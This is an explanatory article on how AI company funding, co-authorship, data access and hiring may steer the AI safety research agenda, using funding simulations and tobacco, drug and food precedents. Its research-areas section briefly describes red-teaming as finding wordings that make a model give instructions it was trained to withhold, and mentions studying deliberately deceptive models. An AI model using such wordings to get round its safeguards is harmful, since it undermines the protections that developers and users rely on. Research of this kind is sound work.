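# Industry influence on the AI safety research agenda through funding and co-authorship

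## What industry influence on AI safety research means

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how people can prevent it. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of this work, as do the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew far more citations for safety work than any of six leading American universities. The companies also fund some outside research and decide how closely outsiders may examine most of the leading models. Critics suspect that these advantages let companies choose the field's questions. They fear that this steers research towards testing models and studying their inner workings, and away from theory, the regulation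 of AI companies and the harm that people meet in everyday use.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research, which affects every count of the field's papers. The broadest definition covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), and argue that it fits badly with some of the ways safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Delaney, Guest and Williams used a much narrower definition to sort 80 papers from three companies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They counted only technical work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. This excluded papers on deleting a person's private data from a model, which the Safety Conception would include. Strauss and colleagues counted both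 technical and policy research on models before and after release. They called all of it "AI governance research", a term that usually means the study of laws, institutions and incentives.

### The research areas

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might test whether a chatbot can help an untrained person design a biological weapon. In red-teaming, the researcher plays the attacker and tries to make a model misbehave. Researchers often look for wordings that get a model to give instructions its developer trained it to withhold.

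A language model consists of a huge set of numbers. Its developers can see every one of them but cannot tell from them why the model behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers try to translate the numbers into concepts that people understand. For example, they ask where a model stores the concept of deception, and whether the model's behaviour changes when they strengthen or weaken that concept.

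Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developer intends. Alignment theorists use definitions and proofs rather than experiments. In the branch called agent foundations, they try to define loose ideas such as "agency" and "optimisation" mathematically. A theorist might ask under what conditions a system will provably respect a limit while pursuing a goal.

Governance researchers study the rules and incentives around AI, and might ask how AI companies influence the laws that bind them. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that one of the most common methods was to persuade officials that regulation stifles innovation. Other researchers study products already in use, and might ask whether months of conversation with a companion chatbot leave teenagers more isolated.

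Safety work and product work overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful to paying customers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges a long-running debate over whether this work was "really" safety research, and says that it was. A company can therefore do a lot of work in the name of safety that it would have had commercial reasons to do anyway.

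### Findings and questions

A company that pays for a study of its product may influence what the study finds, through the design, the statistics or the decision to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta. When Meta's researchers measured Facebook's benefits to well-being, they accepted a result as significant at p < 0.1, a threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten. When Meta and outside academics looked for harmful effects on the 2020 American election, they used a stricter correction for the number of tests. Under that correction, a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have been under the looser rule.

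A company can also influence which questions people study without changing any findings. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* quotes two alcohol researchers, Andreasson and McCambridge, who make the same distinction. They treat bias in a study's design and reporting separately from the commercial choice of its topic, and they expect that choice to alter the research agenda.

Honest and correct studies can add up to a skewed agenda because policy depends on a chain of evidence. People have to notice a possible harm, show what causes it, and work out a remedy and its cost. If one of those steps isn't funded, regulators have little to act on, however sound the rest of the literature is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta published work on how Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and turn out to vote. Each result may well be true, but a reader who saw only those results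 would misjudge the platform.

Access to data can have the same effect. For years social media companies gave researchers some data on what users shared but very little on what users saw or how the ranking systems worked, so researchers studied users. Readers of the resulting papers could conclude that misinformation came mostly from users' habits, even though no one had falsified anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call research that draws attention away from a product in this way "distraction science", as when tobacco companies promoted studies of asbestos and lung cancer. They call it "industrial selection" when a company funds scientists whose methods and interests already suit it and then leaves them to work as they please. Peer review offers little protection against either, because reviewers assess only the papers submitted to them and can't correct for research that was never done.

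Most of their evidence concerns social media. They mainly argue that people should expect the same for AI, which is reasonable but not a demonstration.

Governments and charities also influence research agendas whenever they fund one topic over another, so influence is not improper in itself. Agenda capture is the stronger accusation that a field's priorities have come to serve the sponsor ahead of the public.

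### How company resources reach the field

The most direct channel is in-house research. Company staff choose the question and run the study, and they usually need the company's approval to publish. Delaney and colleagues list reasons a company might keep safety work private, including the fear of helping a competitor and the effort of writing a paper. In co-authorship, company staff and outsiders work on a question together. Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" such collaboration between the companies and universities in their sample.

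Industry money reaches researchers in two main ways. With a direct grant, a company picks the researchers it funds, and such grants can be hard to trace. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who received its funding or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. In a pooled fund, several backers contribute and a separate body selects the projects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs one called the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* disclaims any influence over the selection.

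Companies also give researchers access to models that outsiders could not otherwise study, and computing credits to run experiments. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships typically place tight limits on what researchers can see and require corporate approval before publication.

Companies also influence research through jobs, because students who hope to work at a company have a reason to study what it studies. People carry their interests from one employer to the next. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the career of Guidelight's head through OpenAI, a Georgetown University research centre and a philanthropic fund. Guidelight is one of a group of organisations that promote independent evaluation.

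Finally, people who became rich through AI companies donate to safety work. For example, Transluce, a charity that evaluates AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) tied the next wave of these donations to AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public.

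### Four explanations of the present mix

Strauss and colleagues found that companies' own safety papers concentrate on training and testing models before release. Four explanations could account for this focus and for the wider field's priorities, and more than one may be right.

Critics think companies steer safety research. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, written for ARM Fund, which supports researchers outside the companies, argues that a company working on risk will prefer solutions that improve its finances. Delaney and colleagues examined how such incentives would apply to each research topic, considering a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback would help a company in all three areas. Building a deliberately deceptive model to study deception could hurt it by alarming the public, encouraging new regulation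 and giving a court evidence that the company knew of a danger. Companies can steer research this way without an executive ordering it, if some projects get funding easily and others do not.

According to the comparative advantage explanation, each party does what it is best placed to do. OpenAI takes this view when it reserves work on frontier models for the companies and looks to outsiders for theory. The companies' advantage is recent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that less than a decade ago an academic could afford to train a language model. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the necessary data, computing power and talent have since become concentrated in private firms. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) worried about commercial influence but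 still valued what companies could offer, above all their data on how people use AI.

Comparative advantage does not easily explain why companies don't publish heavily on everyday harms, since they hold records of everyday use that nobody else has. It also fits poorly with their work on interpretability. Delaney and colleagues note that academics can do much of this research without the largest models, yet it was the second-largest category among the company papers they sorted. They suggest that Anthropic's history and values may be the reason.

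One explanation for the AI safety research agenda is that it grew out of values and priorities that donors and researchers already held. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that advanced AI could threaten human existence. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into a list of five technical problems. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available, gave the field donors and recruits. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. On this account, companies inherited an agenda that they did not write. But the agenda was not fully separate from companies, because several of the researchers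 who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked at Google and OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that much of the wealth of some of the field's main donors depends on AI.

The simplest explanation is that researchers go where they can make progress, and large models made experiments possible. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the range of possible systems and failures is too wide to explore "from the armchair alone", and that some safety methods work only on large models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* calls the strong form of this view the capability-enabled safety hypothesis. Anthropic sells large models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity that long championed agent foundations, also moved away from that work because its staff doubted it would produce results in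 time.

Other theorists continue their work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians a list of open problems and points them to a conference, several institutes and a collection of computer-checked proofs. If such tools make theory easier and researchers favor tractable problems, there should be more theoretical work, whatever companies choose to fund. Published lists probably also exaggerate the dominance of tractable topics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems".

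The explanations lead to different expectations about the record:

| Explanation | Topics | Timing | Who publishes what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company steering | Much work that helps products, reputation or compliance; little that could bring regulation or lawsuits, even where companies hold the best data | Shifts follow company money, product launches and legal threats | Company staff and grantees avoid threatening questions that equally able researchers without ties take up |
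| Comparative advantage | Companies cover whatever needs large models, computing power or usage data, including everyday harms | Outsiders enter a topic soon after they gain access | Companies and outsiders divide the topics, and outsiders fill the gaps |
| Priorities already held | Catastrophic risks from future systems come before everyday harms, in theory and governance as well as experiments | The emphasis is older than large company spending | Groups with the same beliefs and no company money publish a similar mix |
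| Tractability | Anything that researchers can test on existing models, including everyday harms | Experimental work jumps when capable models appear | Company, university and charity researchers all shift at about the same time |

### What would count as proof

A lopsided set of company papers proves little, because it is consistent with all of these explanations. Proving that industry money steered the field requires comparing the field as it is with the field as it would have been without that money.

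Industry funding can reduce a topic's share of the field without reducing the amount of work on it. Suppose a field produces 100 papers a year, 20 of them theoretical, and companies then pay for another 100 papers, all on evaluations. Theory falls from 20% of the field to 10%, even though no theorist has stopped working. If the companies had instead hired ten of the theorists to run evaluations, the field would have lost theoretical work. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the field with what it would have been without company funding.

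Nobody can observe what AI safety research would look like without industry influence, so researchers need something else to compare the actual field with. They could follow grant applicants who were rejected and see what they studied instead. The Alignment Project, for example, drew more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees, so a researcher could follow the shortlisted applicants who missed out. A sudden change in funding would also help. Chen asks what would happen to safety funding if AI companies lost 80% of their value. Such a crash would cut donations from their staff, but it would disrupt research in so many other ways that the effect of losing those donations might be hard to isolate.

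Following individual researchers before and after a grant would miss industrial selection, because under industrial selection no individual changes their research. Comparing funded with unfunded researchers could understate industry's influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) raises the possibility that industry's incentives affect which questions seem worth pursuing and which answers earn grants and tenure. If so, the work of unfunded researchers shifts in the same direction as that of funded researchers.

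Asking researchers is easier but less reliable. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, earlier studies disagreed about whether industry skews academic agendas, and all of them relied on case studies or on surveys and interviews with people who may not notice outside influences on their own choices. Internal documents are better evidence of intent. Four Meta employees gave such documents to the US Congress and alleged that company lawyers had told researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as on children using virtual-reality headsets, for fear of regulation. They also alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, it is a clear example of a company preventing research on a question.

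Proof that companies steered AI safety research would not establish capture, because their money might have moved researchers to questions that matter more to the public than the ones they dropped. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that this did not happen.

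## How funding can shift a field without changing anyone's findings

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to compare an imaginary community of researchers with and without a sponsor, a comparison that isn't available for real fields. A simulation can show that a kind of influence would work and which conditions it needs, but not how much of that influence any real field has experienced.

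### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, asked whether a sponsor could mislead a field in which every researcher was honest. In their example, makers of heart drugs in the 1980s funded researchers who measured patients' heart rhythms rather than deaths.

In their simulation, 20 researchers choose between withholding a drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving it, which succeeds 45% of the time. The researchers do not know these rates. In each round, each researcher tests the option they currently think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

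Holman and Bruner then made the community more realistic. They gave the researchers different methods, so that two people testing the same drug could measure different success rates. Each researcher's rate came from a bell-shaped distribution around the true one, and a wider bell meant more varied methods. They also let some researchers run more trials than others, between 50 and 100 a round. Finally, they added turnover. In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves, and the newcomer who takes the place copies the method of an existing researcher. More productive researchers attract more imitators:

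chance of copying researcher *k* = *k*'s trials per round ÷ everyone's trials per round

The sponsor funds any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds researchers who would see the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. The money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round and doesn't directly change the recipient's beliefs or methods. But colleagues see more of the recipient's results, and newcomers copy the recipient more often. A researcher who goes from 75 trials to 175 becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer as an unfunded colleague who still runs 75.

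Varied methods made the community less reliable even without a sponsor. Funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better option, and larger grants reduced that likelihood further. When everyone used the same method, the sponsor had no effect because it had nobody to single out for funding.

Holman and Bruner quote three industry scientists who called suspicion of company researchers "completely irrational", since those researchers trained at the same universities as everyone else. In the simulation, however, the field reaches the wrong conclusion even though the sponsor corrupts no one.

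The sponsor in this simulation has an unrealistic advantage, because it knows from the start what success rate each researcher's method will produce. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real funder has this information, and suspected that this assumption produced the result. They built a version with 100 scientists and a sponsor that learns by trial and error. The sponsor becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a welcome result and less likely after an unwelcome one. Half the time it chooses at random, so it keeps finding new people. Contrary to their expectations, the sponsor still disrupted the consensus, and when methods varied enough it led the scientists to accept the wrong answer. An AI company that funds outside research is in much the same position, because it can read an applicant's past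 papers but can't know what future ones will find.

Both simulations concern a question with a right answer, whereas the topics on a research agenda, such as interpretability and governance, are not rival answers to one question. The copying in the simulations still applies to topics. If students take up the topics of the supervisors with the most money and the most papers, a sponsor can expand a topic in the same way as it expands a method. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) explicitly makes this extension, stating that a sponsor can select researchers by their topic even if their methods are excellent.

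Companies can shift a field by choosing which researchers to fund only if those researchers differ in their methods or priorities. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that the rules for bringing a drug to market limit this industrial selection because they narrow the range of methods. AI safety researchers have no comparable rules about what to study, and they disagree about which problems matter, so a sponsor can choose among many people with different priorities.

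### A worked example

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who evaluate models and 100 who work on theory. Each generation of theorists trains just enough students to replace itself, while company money lets each generation of evaluators train 1.5 times its own number. After three generations there are about 338 evaluators and still 100 theorists, so evaluators have gone from half the field to about 77% of it without anyone changing topic or publishing anything false.

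The effect on theory depends on whether the field can grow. If it can, there are now about 338 evaluators and still 100 theorists. If the field is limited to 200 jobs, there are about 154 evaluators and 46 theorists, so theory has lost more than half of its posts.

Outside money can offset the sponsor, depending on when it arrives and who receives it:

| Outside money | Evaluators per theorist after three generations | Evaluators' share |
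|---|---|---|
| None | 3.375 | 77% |
| Lets theorists train 1.25 times as many students from the start | 1.73 | 63% |
| Lets theorists train 1.5 times as many from the start | 1 | 50% |
| Lets theorists train 1.5 times as many, but only in the third generation | 2.25 | 69% |
| Goes to whichever group is larger, and multiplies its students by a further 1.2 | 4.86 | 83% |

Matching the sponsor's funding late stops the gap from widening but does not close it. The theorists would need a period of better funding than the evaluators to return to equal numbers. In the last row, the groups start with equal numbers, so the outside money begins to favour evaluators in the second generation and then compounds the sponsor's advantage.

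Holman and Bruner found the same danger when they added an independent funding agency to their simulation. At first the agency funded every researcher above a certain level of output. Some researchers reached that level only because industry paid for their trials, so they received money from both. The community did worse than it had without the agency. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging applicants, the community did considerably better.

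Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could follow the second policy, because researchers often fail to disclose who paid them. They instead tested a funder that chooses at random, and found that the sponsor could then reverse the consensus only in a community with more varied methods. They suggest that research lotteries, which usually admit only proposals that have passed a quality check, may work better than funding by merit. But they did not simulate a merit-based funder, so the comparison rests on two models with different assumptions.

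How quickly funding can shift a field depends on how long it takes to train new researchers. If each generation needs a five-year doctorate, three generations take 15 years, and only ten years have passed since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Growth through doctoral students alone is thus unlikely to explain much of the field's present mix. Fellowships that train people in a few months could change it much faster.

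### Sharing only the convenient results

Industrial selection changes who does research. A company can also influence what everyone else hears about research without interfering with the researchers. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this with three kinds of participant.

Scientists compare an old option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often. They share results and revise their beliefs as in the previous simulations. Policy makers do no experiments. They start out doubting the new option, and each listens to some of the scientists. A propagandist who wants the old option to win can see every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only real results that happen to favour the old option.

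In many runs the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. On average, a policy maker's confidence in the new option changes each round like this:

new confidence = old confidence × pull of the scientists × pull of the propagandist

The scientists' pull is greater than 1 and the propagandist's is less than 1, so policy makers move towards whichever side has the stronger pull. If the propagandist's pull is stronger, a longer scientific debate does more harm.

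The propagandist depends on chance results that mislead, and small studies produce more of them. Suppose the new option succeeds 55% of the time. A study with ten trials has about a 26% chance of recording fewer than five successes, which makes the better option look worse. Twenty scientists each running one such study would give the propagandist about five misleading results per round. With 100 trials per study the chance falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Weatherall and colleagues therefore recommend funding a few large studies rather than many small ones.

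They also found that more research can leave policy makers worse informed. If each policy maker has time to listen to only a fixed number of scientists, additional scientists mostly give the propagandist more flukes to use. In the version where the propagandist has to run its own experiments and publish the favourable ones, extra scientists always help, because they add honest evidence and the propagandist cannot use their mistakes.

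The policy makers in this model never notice that one source always leans the same way, and they may count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, which weakened the propagandist without changing the general pattern. They did not simulate policy makers who learn to distrust a source, though they suggest such distrust as a defence.

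Selective sharing does not directly change what scientists study, because the scientists in the simulation never hear from the propagandist. It could change this indirectly if the misled officials also controlled research budgets. It also works well with industrial selection, because a sponsor can first pay for more of the kind of research that helps its case and then publicise the most helpful results.

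### Accurate research that distracts

Selective sharing works when some results are misleading by chance. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) shows step by step how distraction science can mislead people even when its conclusions are right.

They use the example of Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise and obesity. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks cause obesity in a population and a 40% chance that inactivity does. Learning that obesity has risen should make the official more suspicious of both, and in the model the probabilities rise to about 77% and 52%. A good study then establishes that inactivity is a cause. Since inactivity accounts for some of the rise, sugar has less to explain, and its probability falls to about 63%. The official has reasoned correctly, and no one has produced evidence about sugar.

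O'Connor and Freeborn point out that the sponsor chose which truth to supply, in answer to the objection that the official is better off for having learnt something true. An official who had seen equally thorough research on sugar might have become more confident about both causes. Their calculation assumes that the two causes are unrelated, which they acknowledge may be false.

The same could happen with companion chatbots. Suppose officials know that some teenagers who use them have become withdrawn. A company then funds a sound study showing that many of these teenagers were lonely beforehand, which makes the chatbot look less responsible. But if lonely teenagers use chatbots more and become lonelier as a result, the two causes are linked, and the study is much weaker evidence about the chatbot's role than it appears. Determining that role would require research on the product itself,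 which the company has little reason to fund.

### Which mechanisms change the questions

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a wider set of methods that technology companies can use. Most of them can affect both the questions that researchers study and the answers they reach, but usually one effect is stronger:

| Mechanism | Effect on questions | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Burying internal research | Strong: outsiders may not learn that a harm exists | Strong: the published evidence looks too favourable |
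| Selective publishing | Moderate: readers follow up the published topics | Strong: failures and harms are missing |
| Design choices | Weak, unless other researchers copy the design | Strong: the choice of measure can hide an effect |
| Selective funding | Strong when a company selects by topic | Strong when it selects by method |
| Distraction | Strong: work on other causes expands | Weak for each study, strong for the overall picture |
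| Restricted access | Strong: some questions become impossible to study | Moderate: incomplete data can distort results |

When a company buries its research, outsiders can lose both the findings and a strong lead to follow. Meta had studied Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health, but the public learnt of some findings of harm only when a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked the documents.

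Selective publishing is hard to detect from outside. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company about an attempt that failed, but they think it had probably made earlier attempts without success. Hate speech had also peaked during the protests of 2020 and was declining across platforms, so even a useless measure might have seemed to work.

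A study of fact-checking notes on Twitter, now X, shows how study design can affect a result. The researchers measured how much a note reduced engagement with a post after the note appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring total sharing would have made the notes look much less effective. Anyone with the data could still investigate whether notes work.

A company that restricts access to its data can prevent outside researchers from studying some questions at all. Meta's researchers found that "eating disorder adjacent" material made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, which promotes transparent research, Meta agreed to give four outside laboratories data about teenage users. The laboratories may not ask what content those teenagers saw, engaged with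 or shared, so they cannot check Meta's internal finding, however careful their work is.

Poor access can also do unintended damage. Researchers in an earlier Meta programme, Social Science One, waited almost two years for data. They had published several papers before they discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Meta did this on purpose.

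These cases were chosen to illustrate each mechanism, so they don't show how common any mechanism is. The distinction in the table still matters for judging remedies, because publishing a study's data and methods helps readers catch a bad design but, like peer review, cannot make up for studies that nobody did.

### When company money adds and when it crowds out

In the models discussed so far, the sponsor does only harm, partly because the people who built them set out to study harm. Company money might instead increase the total amount of research, let public funders concentrate on neglected topics, or pay for methods that everyone can use. The same company grant can help or hurt neglected topics, depending on how other funders respond and whether the field can find more people.

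The effect of a company's funding on a field can depend on how other funders respond. Suppose a charity spends $6 million a year on evaluations and $4 million on theory, and a company then begins to spend $6 million on evaluations. The charity could leave evaluations to the company and move all its money to theory, which would then have $10 million, while evaluations would have as much as before. This is the hopeful version of the division of labour that OpenAI favours. But if the charity ranks applicants by how much they have published, it might move $2 million from theory to evaluations because evaluators now have more papers, which would halve the budget for theory.

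Money is also easier to replace than people. If a company recruits software engineers who would otherwise have built products, safety research gains staff without taking any from theory. If it recruits from the few dozen people who can do a certain kind of theory, a charity cannot quickly fund replacements, and its extra money may mostly raise the salaries of those who remain. Crowding out is therefore most likely in small specialisms that take years to learn, and less likely where newcomers can become useful in a few months.

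Shared methods are the strongest argument for sponsorship. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among its sharpest critics, accept that collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise obtain and helps their ideas reach real products, and they do not want to separate universities from industry completely. A company that releases free software for examining a model's internal workings also makes research cheaper for people it has never funded, including its critics. But the software would do little for someone studying how chatbots affect schools, so research on both topics might grow while the gap between them widened.

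Competition between sponsors could correct some of the imbalance. O'Connor and Freeborn note that the sugar industry was funding research on fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups were funding research on sugar. AI companies could gain from studies that expose flaws in a competitor's model. They have less reason to fund research on harms that all their products share, or on rules that would cost all of them money. Research on those topics depends more on governments and charities, or on industries that would bear the losses, such as insurance.

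## What sponsored research did in tobacco, drugs and food

The record of how sponsors changed research is unusually full for tobacco, because lawsuits in the United States forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents in the 1990s. Researchers can compare what the companies told the public with what their executives and lawyers wrote to one another. The evidence on drugs and food comes mostly from comparing industry-sponsored studies with other studies.

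### The tobacco research council

In 1952 *Reader's Digest* warned Americans that scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. Two years later the cigarette companies replied with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to work closely with public-health experts. They also founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its stated purpose was to fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* cites company documents showing that the industry wanted it for public relations, to persuade people that smoking had not been proved harmful.

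The council's advisory board of respected scientists did not review every project. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions and also helped design studies and publicise the results. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to such "special projects". *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), an analysis of documents from the company Brown & Williamson and others, concluded that scientific merit played little role in choosing outside projects.

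According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies, the lawyers refused any proposal that accepted that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. The council preferred to fund the basic biology of cancer, or projects that might attribute lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. Law firms that represented the companies paid for similar work on genes, stress and low-protein diets. The first chairman of the council's advisory board testified in 1960 that the council had funded no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the council's grantees said their work had anything to do with how smoking affects health.

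Research unrelated to smoking was still useful to the companies. In 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which led to nearly 2,600 papers. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received its grants. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote in 1978 that the special projects also helped find scientists who might testify for the industry.

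Few of the grantees seem to have shared the industry's official view of smoking. *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) found that the vast majority thought smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of those surveyed strongly believed that smoking caused most lung-cancer deaths. The industry replied that it chose studies without regard to their results. That may have been true of much of the council's work. A sponsor that controls the topic has little need to control the researcher's opinions, and a study of cell biology was unlikely to embarrass a cigarette company whatever it found.

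The amount of smoking research the council prevented is harder to estimate. Some grantees would presumably have studied the same cells with public money. The council could keep its grantees from investigating cigarettes, but scientists with other funders continued to do so, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer.

The companies also tried to influence those other funders. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Philip Morris and R. J. Reynolds worked with politicians to block public funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed the industry.

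### Who reviewed the projects

By the 1980s researchers had linked tobacco smoke to lung cancer in nonsmokers. In 1988 Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which ran two programmes. Scientists on an advisory board reviewed the projects in one, which awarded $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993. Tobacco executives reviewed the projects in the other, which awarded $4.0 million.

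Seventy per cent of the projects reviewed by the scientists concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of those reviewed by the executives concerned tobacco smoke, but most of these measured people's exposure to it rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the larger, scientist-reviewed programme gave the industry credibility and drew attention to other pollutants. The smaller programme may have supplied data for the industry's claim that non-smokers breathed in too little smoke to suffer serious harm.

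The centre dropped tobacco smoke from its mission statement in 1992. The scientists on its board could therefore judge every proposal fairly and still oversee a programme that mostly avoided the sponsors' product. Anyone assessing a pooled fund for AI safety should check both who writes the call for proposals and who scores the applications.

Six of the centre's researchers testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. Witnesses used one of the centre's studies to argue that good ventilation made smoking restrictions unnecessary. A congressional subcommittee later found that the study's data had been altered and fabricated.

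A legal settlement dissolved both the council and the centre in 1998. Philip Morris set up a similar programme two years later, and three of its six scientific advisers had past ties to the centre. In 2006 a court barred American tobacco companies from re-creating the dissolved bodies in form or function, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts.

### Reviews of passive smoking

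In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published an analysis of 106 review articles from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews reached that conclusion.

The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were therefore 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, the ratio was still 88 (95% confidence interval 16 to 477).

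BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm, but it mistook a ratio of odds for a ratio of probabilities. Authors with ties found no harm in 94% of their reviews and other authors in 13%, so those with ties were about seven times as likely to do so, which is still a large difference. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding source.

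Bero concludes that the association with sponsorship did not depend on the quality of the reviews. The evidence about quality is much less clear, because its estimated odds ratio was 1.5 with a confidence interval from below 0.1 to 67.5. Quality could therefore have mattered a great deal in either direction. The analysis also can't distinguish authors who changed their minds after taking tobacco money from authors whom the companies recruited because they already doubted the danger.

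An earlier study by Bero and colleagues comes closer to measuring how sponsorship affects which questions researchers study. They compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with 100 randomly chosen journal articles on the same subject. Health effects were assessed in 22% of the symposium articles and 49% of the journal articles. The tobacco industry had sponsored only six of the 11 symposia, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sponsorship.

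### Drugs and medical devices

For drugs and medical devices, researchers have far more studies to compare. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined them in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. In August 2026 Cochrane still carried the 2017 edition, whose evidence ends in 2015.

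| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product appears effective | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

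If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The result on harms is too uncertain to show a difference either way. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

To find the cause, they then checked the studies for common flaws, such as poor randomisation, patients dropping out and unreported outcomes. Sponsored and independent studies did about equally well on these. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives the treatment. The standard checks for bias therefore could not explain the favourable results.

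Part of the explanation may be the questions that companies choose. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of drug trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the new treatment with a placebo, another product of the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A flawless trial against a placebo can make a new drug look good without showing doctors whether it is better than a rival company's drug.

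Some of the gap may come from differences between the products rather than from bias. A company that drops weak drugs early will run its large trials mostly on drugs that work. Cochrane compared groups of studies and could not assign sponsors at random, so its comparison does not rule this out.

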